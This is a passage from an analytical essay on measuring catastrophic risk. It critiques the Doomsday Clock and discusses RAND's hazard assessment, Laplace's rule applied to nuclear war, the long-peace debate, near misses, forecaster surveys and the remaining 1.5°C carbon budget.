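Langsdorf drew the Clock as a countdown, which would make it a measure of the window, or the time left to act. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) also describes it that way. But in the same article, Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's president, calls it "a metaphor for the amount of danger that we're in", which is closer to a hazard rate. A window gets shorter every year unless something reopens it, whereas the Clock wouldn't move if it showed a constant hazard. The hand stayed at three minutes from 1984 to 1988 and at 100 seconds from 2020 to 2023, so in practice the Bulletin seems to treat the Clock as showing a level of danger.

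The Bulletin does not give a numerical probability of global catastrophe. Its board called the probability "very high" in 2015 and found the danger "even greater" in 2017.

The Clock has no defined scale, so even the size of a move is ambiguous. The largest proportional move was in 1960, when the time to midnight went from two minutes to seven. If danger is inversely proportional to the time shown, the one-second move of 2025 raised it by 1.1%, which no panel could detect, and the danger in 2026, at 85 seconds, was 12 times as great as in 1991, at 17 minutes. If the chance of disaster instead rises evenly from zero at 17 minutes to 100% at midnight, 85 seconds means a 92% chance. Both conversions are probably wrong, and Benedict's explanation gives no reason to prefer either.

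The Doomsday Clock also has limited room to move before midnight. Between 2015 and 2020 its hand advanced by 80 seconds, or 16 a year, and at that pace it would have reached midnight in the spring of 2026. The Bulletin has since moved it in smaller steps. It changed from minutes to seconds to address rapid global changes, according to the Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons* (2026). Lack of room would explain the smaller steps as well as slower growth in the danger would, so they are not evidence of slower growth.

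The Bulletin explained the one-second move by saying that the world was already so close to the precipice that any move should count as a sign of "extreme danger". This describes the level of danger, and it would also have applied in a year when the clock didn't move. The antiwar group World BEYOND War objected that one second was too little. Its *Doomsday Clock Needs Adjusting* calls the move a "hedge" against the possibility that the trends continue and disaster still doesn't come.

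The other reason for the 2025 move was that leaders had failed to change course. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported no "calamitous new developments" in nuclear weapons during 2024, but said that old concerns had continued or worsened. Another year of a growing danger, such as China's expanding arsenal, is a reason to move the hand, but another year of inaction on a danger that merely persists does not change the hazard rate.

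It is hard to say whether 85 seconds to midnight in 2026 is worse than 120 seconds in 1953. The Bulletin evidently thinks so, since in 2020 it called the international situation more dangerous than "even at the height of the Cold War". To support that, someone would have to judge both years by the same standard. But in 1953 one editor was thinking about hydrogen bombs, while the board in 2026 was also considering rising seas, engineered germs and software. A setting shows at most that whoever was in charge thought things had become better or worse since the last one, and the standard could have drifted a long way over 27 such judgements without anyone noticing.

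Benedict wrote in 2015 that the Bulletin had moved the hand away from midnight almost as often as towards it. At that time it had made 8 moves away and 13 towards, and the count is now 8 to 19. Up to and including 1991 there were seven moves each way, but 12 of the 13 since have been towards midnight. This pattern does not prove bias, because a hazard rate can rise for decades, and the very optimistic setting of 1991 left a lot of room to move forward.

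The 1995 move is harder to defend as a measurement. The Bulletin moved the clock three minutes closer to midnight because hopes of a peace dividend were fading and American hard-liners were slowing "the rollback in global nuclear forces". By that account, arsenals were still shrinking, only more slowly than people had hoped. Much of the explanation reads like disappointment, though poorly guarded nuclear material in the former Soviet Union was a stronger reason.

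### More threats on one dial

For sixty years the Clock was about nuclear war. In 2007 the Bulletin widened it to cover nuclear energy, climate change and technologies such as synthetic biology, as Hanes reports for History.com. That year it also moved the hand from seven minutes before midnight to five. Part of that move may reflect a new danger, because North Korea had just tested a nuclear weapon. But carbon dioxide had been accumulating long before the board began to consider it, and nobody outside the board can tell how much of the two-minute change came from counting an old danger for the first time.

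An assessment that adds a hazard partway through can report rising risk when the total is falling. Suppose the yearly risk from nuclear war falls from 1% to 0.6%, while the risk from another hazard stays at 0.5%. The total falls from about 1.5% to 1.1%, but a panel that starts counting the second hazard halfway through will report a rise from 1% to 1.1%.

Adding climate change may still have been right, since a measure of danger to civilisation would also be flawed if it left out a large danger. The problem is that the Bulletin publishes a single figure and did not recalculate the old settings to include climate change. The futurist Anders Sandberg raised a different objection in 2016, that mixing so many threats together could paralyse people who might otherwise make progress on one of them.

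New knowledge can also move the Clock's hand. The 2026 statement includes "mirror life" among the developments that have increased catastrophic risks. Mirror bacteria would be made of mirror images of the molecules in living things, and they might escape the natural controls on ordinary bacteria and spread through every ecosystem. In December 2024, scientists from nine countries announced that they had recognised this danger and urged that nobody create such cells. Unlike the expiry of New START, which was a change in the world, the announcement reported a discovery about a danger that may have been growing for years as laboratory methods improved. If anything, the announcement probably made the world slightly safer.

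### The Cuban missile crisis

The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The nuclear chemist Harrison Brown began writing a guest editorial for the Bulletin on 24 October (Wargowski, 2022, *Deja vu and nuclear roulette*). He was on a plane to Washington and unsure that the piece would ever appear. "Midnight is upon us," he wrote, in a passage that Slashdot's *Doomsday Clock Panel To Set Risk of Global Catastrophe* reproduces from the Guardian. The Clock next moved in 1963, back to 12 minutes.

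Benedict's explanation is that people knew too little at the time about the standoff or how it would end. Afterwards the two governments set up a direct communications link and signed the test ban treaty, which justified the move away from midnight. Even a hostile article, UnHerd's *It's time for the doom-mongers to clock off* (2020), accepts that the crisis ended too quickly for the Clock to respond. Rabinowitch also argued that the Clock should reflect basic changes in the continuous danger of the nuclear age, not the ups and downs of international politics.

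This is a good reason for not moving the hand during a two-week crisis, but a measure of continuous danger should include the chance of such a crisis. If an ordinary year carries a 0.5% risk of nuclear war and a crisis carries 10%, one crisis is about as dangerous as twenty ordinary years, and the long-run danger depends heavily on how often crises occur. In 1960 Rabinowitch had moved the hand back five minutes because the superpowers seemed eager to avoid direct confrontation, but two years later they confronted each other directly. He may have been wrong about the danger, or right about it and unlucky. If he had attached probabilities to his settings, people could at least have started to compare them with events. The psychologist Steven Pinker finds it absurd that the hand was further from midnight in 1962 than in 2007, which he considers a far calmer year.

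Benedict replies to such criticism that the Clock "is not a forecasting tool". Bell calls it "a call to action" and adds that there is still time to fix the problems. Benedict compares the Bulletin to a doctor who studies lab tests and x-rays, talks to the patient and the family, and then judges what could happen without treatment. The comparison describes the board's work reasonably well, but doctors know what happened to thousands of earlier patients, while the Bulletin has only one world to observe, and that world has survived so far. Benedict says it has survived because leaders have heeded warnings and negotiated. She may be right, but this reasoning supports the warnings whatever happens, since survival is taken to show that they worked and a catastrophe would have been taken to show that they were justified.

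Some critics go too far in the other direction. A later article in UnHerd argues that talk of nuclear apocalypse "conflates reality with fear". It claims that nuclear use in a conventional war is now practically inconceivable because Russia has not carried out its threats in Ukraine. A few years without a nuclear explosion are weak evidence for that claim, just as 24 successful flights were weak evidence that the space shuttle was safe.

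### Blue dots and threatening faces

Experiments in psychology suggest how a panel's standard could drift without anyone intending it. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked them to mark each as blue or not blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue side of the range throughout. For the other, the share of blue dots fell after the first 200 and stayed at 6% from the 351st onwards. The first group judged colours the same way at the end as at the start. By the end, the second group called some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

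That result came from only 21 students, but it held up in further versions of the experiment. The shift still appeared when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, and when the drop was sudden. It also appeared when they asked people to stay consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent, although the money seems to have weakened the shift.

More complicated judgements shifted too. In one experiment, 48 students looked at 800 computer-generated faces and decided which were threatening. As threatening faces became rarer, the students began to see threats in faces they had previously judged harmless. In another, people played members of a research ethics board and read 240 proposals. When unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

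A panel that judges threats every year could easily do the same. As the worst threats receded, lesser ones would start to look serious, and the panel would report as much danger as before. Levari and colleagues suggest that organisations working on social problems may fail to notice their own success for this reason. Parts of the Clock's history would fit this explanation, since nuclear arsenals shrank after the Cold War and the board later took on more kinds of danger. In its 2026 statement, the board discusses the rise of autocracies, which it concedes is "not in itself an existential threat".

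The board's task differs from the students', though. The students saw each dot for half a second and judged hundreds in a sitting, while the board makes one judgement at a time about the whole world and publishes its reasons. More importantly, the researchers knew the exact colour of every dot, so they could tell that the students' standard had moved, whereas nobody can measure the total danger to civilisation. And when the researchers reversed the experiment and made blue dots more common, people called fewer borderline dots blue. If dangers have multiplied since 2007, the same effect would lead the board to understate them. So these experiments support the claim that the Clock exaggerates only if we already know that the danger has fallen.

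The direction of the effect varies by task. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) cite many studies, mostly of visual search, in which people looking for a rare target become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target and miss more real ones. An expert who scans the year's events for signs of catastrophe may be doing something closer to visual search than to sorting dots.

The board could test the consistency of its standard with fairly little effort by rating 1962, 1984 and 1991 again every January, alongside the current year. Since the events of those years are fixed, a shift in their ratings would come from a change in how the board judges risk, unless historians had learned something new in the meantime.

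### Six hazards, one at a time

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. The research organisation RAND (2024) wrote the report. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that significantly harms or sets back human civilisation worldwide, which is a lower threshold than the destruction that midnight represents on the Clock.

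RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* treats six hazards separately. For each it covers the causes and uncertainties, estimates the likelihood and consequences where feasible, and asks whether the risk is likely to change in the next decade. In a newsletter of 31 October 2024, RAND summarised the verdicts:

| Hazard | Expected change in the next decade |
|---|---|
| Asteroid and comet impacts | constant or falling |
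| Supervolcanoes | constant or falling |
| Sudden and severe climate change | rising |
| Nuclear war | rising |
| Severe pandemics | rising |
| Artificial intelligence | rising, with large uncertainties |

RAND attributes the four rising risks to human activity. That also helps explain the other two, supervolcanoes and asteroids. Nothing people do in ten years will make supervolcanoes erupt or asteroids arrive more often, but better surveys and deflection missions can make asteroids less dangerous.

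Judging each hazard separately avoids some of the Clock's problems. A reader who disagrees about pandemics can still use the verdict on nuclear war. RAND could also add a seventh hazard without changing its verdicts on the first six, whereas when the Bulletin widened the Clock's scope in 2007, the change affected the only figure it publishes.

RAND also concluded that overall global catastrophic risk has been increasing in recent years and will probably keep increasing. If RAND is right about the four rising hazards, overall risk is almost certainly rising too, even though the other two are steady or falling. One large fall could outweigh several small rises, but asteroid risk has little room to fall. The whole remaining risk from asteroids above 140 metres is only about 0.5% a century, and most of those asteroids would not reach RAND's threshold. However, "rising" could mean anything from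 a slight increase to a doubling.

The assessment's judgements about the next decade are forecasts based on the causes of each hazard. It was the first of its kind, as Roger Pielke Jr. notes in an article for the American Enterprise Institute, so there was no earlier one to compare it with. Three months later the Bulletin also announced that the danger had grown. Both were judging the same wars, arms programmes and temperature records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be.

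## Nuclear and great-power war since 1945

RAND and the Bulletin both judge that the danger of nuclear war is growing. But no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, and there has been no third world war. Those 81 years are evidence about the size of the risk, though the strength of that evidence depends on one's other assumptions. They are much weaker evidence about whether the risk is rising or falling.

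### Laplace's rule of succession

In the 18th century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident anyone can be that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it always has. His answer, the rule of succession, also works for events that have never happened. Let p be the chance of nuclear war in any one year, assume it is the same every year, and begin by treating all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so each quiet year counts against the high values. The chance of war next year is then the average of p, with each value weighted by how well it fits the record (both integrals run from 0 to 1):

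P = ∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = [1/((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [1/(n + 1)] = 1/(n + 2)

After n = 81 years without an event, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/83 chance, or about 1.2%, of one in the next year. The chance of at least one in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1), which is nearly 20% for the next 20 years.

Laplace's rule is weak at the start because, with no record, it puts the chance of nuclear war in the first year at 50%, which hardly anyone would have believed. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* proposes using 1/(n + M + 2), where n is the number of years without nuclear war, and choosing M to give a reasonable figure for the first year, for instance by checking how often the two most powerful countries have begun an all-out war.

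| Chance assumed for the first year | M | Chance next year, after 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 8 | 1.1% |
| 2% | 48 | 0.76% |
| 0.5% | 198 | 0.36% |

Someone who started with an estimate of 50% a year has had to cut it about fortyfold, while someone who started at 0.5% has cut it by less than a third. So the record is good evidence against a very high risk, but it does little to distinguish a risk of 1% a year from one of 0.3%.

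The estimate from Laplace's rule also depends on the unit of time. If a danger has existed for one year without the event happening, the rule gives a 33% chance for the next year when time is counted in years, but 48% when it is counted in months. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, by Sevilla and Erdil, modifies the rule for events that can happen at any moment. After 81 years, counting in years or months gives 1.2%, so the choice makes almost no difference for nuclear war.

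The choice of reference class makes a bigger difference. If the count includes 1945 itself, there is one year with nuclear use and 81 without, and the rule gives 2/84, or 2.4% a year. The record for great-power war is longer. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found about two systemic wars (wars that draw in most of the great powers) a century over the past five hundred years, or 2% a year. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, went back two thousand years and found an average of 93 years between conflicts that killed at least 5 million people, or 1.1% a year. For conflicts that killed at least 50 million, the average gap was about 346 years, or 0.3% a year. Nearly all of those conflicts predate nuclear weapons, which may have made leaders more cautious and have certainly made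 the worst possible war more destructive.

### Whether survivors can trust the record

A stranger objection is that if a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count the quiet years. Survivors find no extinction in their past however dangerous their world has been. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, developed this argument, mainly for natural disasters such as supervolcanoes and asteroid impacts. In their simplest model, a catastrophe has a chance P of happening in some period, and humanity has a chance Q of surviving it. Among the worlds that still have observers, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

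PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom take P, the chance of a catastrophe, as 50% and Q, the chance that observers survive it, as 10%. In 1,000 such worlds, the catastrophe would strike 500, and observers would survive in 50 of those. Observers would also exist in the 500 worlds without a catastrophe, so only 50 of the 550 worlds with observers, or one in 11, would have a catastrophe in their past. Observers who took that share for the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and they conclude that for events certain to extinguish humanity, people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

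The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Thomas accepts that survivors tend to see fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. But long survival is also evidence of a low true rate, since dangerous worlds seldom last, and Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out.

Suppose people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, which they had a 10% chance of surviving. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 or 1/11. The probability of exactly one eruption in 11 periods is 0.54% if the chance is 1/2 and 38.6% if it is 1/11, so the record favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1. Accounting for survival multiplies both probabilities by 10%, which cancels out of the ratio. Once people know how many eruptions there were, their survival gives them no further evidence about how often eruptions happen.

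The usual analogy on the other side is a fishing net with six-inch holes, which can't show how many small fish are in the pond. Thomas replies that the size of the holes is normally unrelated to the fish, whereas the survival of life on Earth depends directly on the hazard. Thomas expects the controversial step to be how to reason about chance when the outcome affects how many observers exist, and philosophers still disagree about that.

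For nuclear war, it makes little difference who is right. A single nuclear strike, or even a war with ten million deaths, would leave billions of people to record it, so Q is practically 1. If there had been a 50% chance of all-out war since 1945 and a 90% chance that humanity would survive it, even the original model would correct the estimate by only about 6%.

### The long peace

In the 1850s the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle wrote that wars were becoming less frequent, citing his country's recent peace of nearly forty years. The First World War began less than sixty years later. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, quotes the passage when discussing modern claims that war is in decline.

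The historian John Lewis Gaddis named the period since 1945 the long peace. Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that it reflects a real change rather than luck. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to an early essay by the risk analyst Nassim Taleb, he points out that wars between great powers, and between developed countries generally, dropped suddenly to almost none. Conquest of territory all but ceased, conscription and military spending as a share of GDP fell, and rich countries stopped treating war with one another as an option. If all this were luck, he argues, France and Germany would be as likely to fight now as they ever were. Pinker wrote the reply around 2012, before Russia annexed Crimea and invaded Ukraine, so his point about conquest is weaker now. But his thesis is more modest than its critics often suggest. He accepts that another great war is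 possible, and says that war may have become less likely while the worst possible war has become more destructive.

Cirillo and Taleb responded by analyzing 565 wars and mass killings that each caused more than 3,000 deaths. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths were 93 years apart on average, so they argue that sixty years without one shows very little. If such conflicts occur at random at that rate, the probability of sixty years without one is 52%. When Cirillo and Taleb scale the death tolls of past wars to today's population, the average gap shortens to 35 years and the probability falls to 18%, so sixty years without such a conflict would still be unremarkable. They conclude that the data are not evidence for or against a lasting change, which is a more cautious conclusion than people usually attribute to them.

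Braumoeller's estimate of two systemic wars a century supports the same conclusion. At 2% a year, the chance of 70 years without one is 24%. The chance falls below 5%, the usual statistical standard for ruling out luck, only after about 150 years.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), Braumoeller tried other measures of how warlike states are. The rate at which countries start conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then dropped by more than half, according to a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019). But the number of countries had also grown, and when Braumoeller counted uses of force per pair of countries that had any reason to fight, he found essentially no change in 200 years. The finding he called the scariest was that small wars are as likely as ever to become enormous ones. With 50 wars a century, there is about a 13% chance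 that one will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle, according to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019). A review from PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, objects that Braumoeller spent much of the book refuting a steady decline over centuries, when Pinker had described a jagged and reversible one, mostly since 1945.

The most explicit test comes from the computer scientist Aaron Clauset. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, explains an analysis first published in 2018. It uses the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War database, which includes a war only if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. Clauset calls a war large if it is in the top quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths:

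| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| of which 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

To test whether chance could produce this pattern, Clauset kept the real starting dates of all 95 wars and gave each one a size drawn at random from the whole list, so that nothing changed in 1945 in the simulations. Of the thousands of histories simulated this way, 62% contained a stretch of at least 64 years with no more than five large wars. Clauset then extended the simulations beyond 2003, assuming large wars would continue to break out every 12.8 years. It took about another 100 years for the long peace to stand out from chance. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, it would have taken only a few decades less.

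The 62% somewhat overstates the case for luck, because it counts a peaceful stretch anywhere in the record. There are reasons to single out 1945 in advance, most obviously nuclear weapons. If 24 large wars were spread at random over 181 years, the chance of five or fewer in a particular 64-year period would be about 10%. This is stronger evidence of a real change, but it would not persuade a sceptic.

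Clauset's figures show nine large wars from 1823 to 1913, about one every ten years. Both sides could use these figures, because the decades after 1945 look very peaceful next to 1914–1939 but only a little calmer than the 19th century.

Statisticians have found several candidates for the year in which the pattern changed. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, put the most likely change in battle deaths at 1950. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, whether or not they adjusted for population. The date is far from certain. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) treats 1939 and 1965 as likely alternatives and tries to narrow the range by adding counts of how often certain words appear in books. This method works only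 if the way people write about war changed when war itself did, which is described in the paper as a strong assumption.

In other studies, the result depends on whether deaths are adjusted for population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds a decline in war deaths relative to world population from 1947 onwards, but no decline in absolute numbers. The relative figure is the right measure of a person's chance of dying in battle. But Clauset points out that population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, even if wars are as frequent and as large as before.

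The people who say that nothing has changed have not shown it either. On Clauset's figures, large wars became half as frequent after 1939, but the test needs more than 160 years of data to confirm a halving, so 64 years are too few to distinguish a real decline from luck. Clauset accepts that the underlying risk may have changed, and infers only that the change can't have been dramatic. In the Nautilus interview *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset gives the waiting time as 100 to 140 years and adds that a model with information about who fought, where and why might shorten it. Much of Pinker's evidence, such as the end of conscription, is information of this kind.

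### Twenty more quiet years

If the yearly risk of nuclear war doubled this year from 1% to 2%, the chance of getting through the next twenty years without a war would fall from 82% to 67%. Someone who initially gave the doubling a 50% chance would still give it a 45% chance after twenty years without a war. It would take almost 300 such years to bring the odds to 20 to 1 against the doubling.

A nuclear war would not settle whether the annual risk is 1% or 2% either. War is twice as likely in any given year at 2% as at 1%, so its occurrence would shift the odds in favor of 2% by a factor of two. Finding out within a decade whether the danger has grown requires evidence from events that happen more often than nuclear wars.

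### Near misses

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. One can take the incident as evidence that the world came close to nuclear war or that the safeguards worked.

It helps to split the yearly risk in two:

yearly risk = dangerous incidents per year × chance that an incident leads to war

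Finding more near misses raises the estimate of how often they happen, but it also lowers the estimated chance that any one of them leads to war. If historians know of five near misses in 81 years, the chance that the next one ends in war is 1/7 by Laplace's rule, and the yearly risk is 0.9%. If newly opened archives raise the count to 50, near misses look ten times as frequent, but the chance that the next one ends in war falls to 1/52, and the yearly risk rises only to 1.2%. Newly discovered near misses may therefore be a poor reason to raise the estimate of yearly risk by much.

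How far each incident got is more informative. If four independent checks stand between a false alarm and a launch, and each fails one time in ten, only one alarm in 1,000 should get past the first three. If one of a few dozen alarms got that far, it would suggest that the checks are weaker than their designers believed, or that they tend to fail together. An alarm that the first check catches is mildly reassuring. Petrov's case lies in between, because the satellites failed but he correctly judged the alarm to be false, and his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch had he reported it as real.

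NASA made a similar mistake before the loss of Challenger. Hot gas had partly eroded the seals on earlier flights, and managers were reassured because the seals had held. Feynman objected that the design didn't allow for any erosion, so the damage was a sign that something was wrong.

A rise in near misses would be evidence of growing danger if safeguards stayed the same and incidents were counted equally thoroughly throughout. Both conditions are hard to establish. Governments keep such incidents secret for decades, so the public record is bound to be less complete for recent years, and a fall in known near misses since the Cold War is partly due to governments having released less information about those years.

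### Warheads, treaties and recent conflicts

The number of nuclear warheads is better measured, and it has fallen for most of the past forty years, from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s to a little over 12,000 by 2025. This has reduced the damage that the largest possible war could do. It is much less clear that it has reduced the chance of a war, because a few hundred warheads are enough for a catastrophe and the decision to use the first one depends on crises and leaders. For the same reason, the growth of China's arsenal does not by itself raise the yearly risk in proportion.

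New START, which capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty limit on their strategic arsenals. Adding warheads takes time, and both sides can choose to stay below the old ceiling. Just before the treaty expired, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists urged them to do so and to exchange data as a sign of good faith. The treaty had also provided for inspections and notifications, although Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Without that information, each side has to guess what the other is building and may plan for the worst. Their estimates of each other's strength could therefore rise even if neither builds anything, and those estimates can then lead to a real build-up.

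Conflicts involving nuclear-armed states are a more direct sign of risk, since any of them could escalate. The Bulletin counts three in 2025. Russia's war in Ukraine continued, with veiled nuclear threats and drones straying into NATO countries. In May, India and Pakistan fought for 88 hours after a terrorist attack in India, using drones and missiles against each other in new ways. In June, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, and the fate of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium remained unclear. Israel and the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026.

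The South Asian ceasefire raises the same question as Petrov's false alarm. It shows that two nuclear powers could stop, but they had already been willing to cross lines they previously respected. The strongest reason to think the hazard rate has risen is that confrontations look more frequent and each seems more likely to lead to war. Communication between nuclear adversaries is one of the things that prevent such escalation, and the Bulletin reports an "almost complete absence of communication on strategic stability" among them. This is still a judgement about a few recent years, with no consistent count of crises since 1945 to compare them with.

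### What forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask people to combine all of this into a single probability. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting political events, for the Forecasting Research Institute study *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* They asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, while a sample of the American public gave 10%. Over roughly twenty years, these come to about 0.26%, 0.05% and 0.5% a year. All are well below Laplace's 1.2%, as they should be, because that figure covers any use of a nuclear weapon in war, and most such uses might kill far fewer people.

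The experts put the probability of reaching 2045 without a nuclear catastrophe at 95% and the superforecasters put it at 99%, so the outcome will not show which group was right. The superforecasters have the better record, but it comes from shorter-term and more ordinary questions. Even forecasters with such records can disagree widely. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022, eight excellent forecasters estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, and their answers ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a factor of four million.

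It is tempting to line up the older surveys that Williams and colleagues list and look for a trend:

| Year | Event | Experts' median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 2005 | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022 | Nuclear weapons reduce humanity by at least 10% by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million before 2045 | 5% | 0.26% |

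But these were one-off surveys of different people about different events, and some of the groups were tiny (11 experts in 1997 and 12 in 2022), so the figures can't show whether expert concern has grown. Measuring a trend would require asking the same panel the same question every year or two. The forecast event didn't happen in the decade after 2005, but that doesn't prove the 2005 survey wrong, since a 20% forecast leaves an 80% chance that the event won't happen. The later article *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* also uses a two-part survey of experts and superforecasters and the threshold of 10 million deaths.

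The share of Americans who thought a nuclear war likely within ten years rose from 34% in late February 2022 to 67% in February 2024. The first poll took place four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, so the invasion itself can't account for the whole rise. The doubling of worry also doesn't measure how much the danger grew.

The most useful part of the 2024 study may be what respondents said would change their estimates of the risk. A war between Russia and NATO would triple their estimate. The median expert saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and said an invasion would roughly double the risk. Many events that make headlines, including another North Korean nuclear test, would not change the median estimate. The experts thought that six policies, including a secure crisis network between leaders, would together halve the risk, but they gave the network only a 15% chance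 of adoption.

The experts' answers about Taiwan imply how their estimate should change if China does not invade. If an invasion has a 25% chance of happening and would raise the estimate from 5% to 10%, then the estimate without an invasion must be about 3.3% for the weighted average to be 5%. So if China has not invaded by 2030, these experts should lower their estimate by about a third, even if nothing else has improved.

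## The 1.5°C climate limit

Scientists can estimate how many years are left to meet the 1.5°C climate target, which nobody can do for preventing a nuclear war. The estimate is possible because governments chose the threshold and researchers track the main cause of the warming every year. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold global warming well below 2°C above late 19th-century levels, and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

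The limit refers to an average over decades, so a single year above 1.5°C doesn't breach it. In 2024 the world was 1.52°C warmer than before industrialisation, partly because of El Niño, a natural warm phase of the Pacific. In 2025 it was 1.39°C warmer, according to IGCC's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* (2026), a briefing from the scientists who update the main climate indicators each year. Human activity accounted for 1.37°C of that.

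### How a carbon budget becomes a number of years

Warming from carbon dioxide (CO2) is roughly proportional to the total amount people have ever emitted, regardless of when they emitted it. This is partly a coincidence. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but oceans and forests also absorb a smaller share of each extra tonne, and the two effects nearly cancel. If emissions stop, the temperature should stay about level, again because two effects roughly cancel. The oceans keep absorbing CO2, which cools the surface, but they also draw less heat out of the air as they warm. A limit on temperature therefore implies a limit on total emissions.

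The best estimate is 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. The remaining carbon budget is what people can still emit without passing the limit:

budget = (limit − past warming − future warming from other pollutants) / (warming per tonne) − recent emissions

Past warming is the average human-caused warming over the latest ten years, so the last term subtracts human emissions since the middle of that decade. It also subtracts a small allowance for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) gives the inputs in the right-hand column. The other column shows the same team's calculation from a year earlier.

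| | From the start of 2025 | From the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Past warming | 1.24°C | 1.24°C |
| Future warming from other pollutants | 0.11°C | 0.10°C |
| Left for CO2 | 0.15°C | 0.16°C |
| The same in billion tonnes | about 340 | about 360 |
| Recent emissions and feedbacks | about 210 | about 220 |
| Remaining budget | 130 | 130 |

(The last column seems to be off by 10 because the inputs are rounded.) People emit about 42 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, so a budget of 130 billion tonnes would last a little more than three years, until early 2029. Extending the temperature trend gives a slightly later date. Human-caused warming is rising by 0.27°C per decade, which would take it from 1.37°C to 1.5°C around 2030.

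If people emitted exactly the budgeted 130 billion tonnes of CO2 and then stopped, the chance of passing 1.5°C would be about 50%. That probability covers only the uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to CO2. The calculation also assumes that methane emissions fall by about half between 2020 and 2050. Depending on what happens to methane and the other pollutants, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, so people may have exceeded it already or may have almost eight years left. When Forster and colleagues include the remaining uncertainties and require a high chance of staying below the limit, the budget is negative.

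### A budget that didn't shrink

The budget was 130 billion tonnes in both years, even though people emitted about 42 billion tonnes in between. Most of a year's emissions enter the formula through past warming, which should rise by almost 0.03°C when the ten-year average moves forward by a year, but in the table it doesn't rise at all. The reason seems to be that the earlier calculation used 1.24°C, the observed warming for 2015–2024, although the team put the human-caused part at 1.22°C. With 1.22°C, the 2025 budget would have been roughly 170 billion tonnes, and the fall to 130 would match a year of emissions almost exactly.

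The longer record supports this reading. The team estimated the budget at 200 billion tonnes for the start of 2024, so it fell by 70 billion tonnes over two years in which people emitted about 84 billion. The whole fall appeared in one edition, which made it too steep for a single year, and the next edition showed no fall.

The revisions over six years are larger and easier to explain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had put the budget at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020, or about 12 years at the current rate. By the start of 2026 it was down to three years, a loss of almost nine. Emissions of about 250 billion tonnes account for six of the lost years. Nearly all of the other three come from better knowledge, mainly of aerosols, the fine particles in smoke and exhaust that reflect sunlight and offset some of the warming. Aerosols will disappear as people burn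 less coal and oil, and newer models suggest that losing them will cause more warming than the IPCC had assumed. That correction cut the budget by about 100 billion tonnes.

### The time to start and the time to finish

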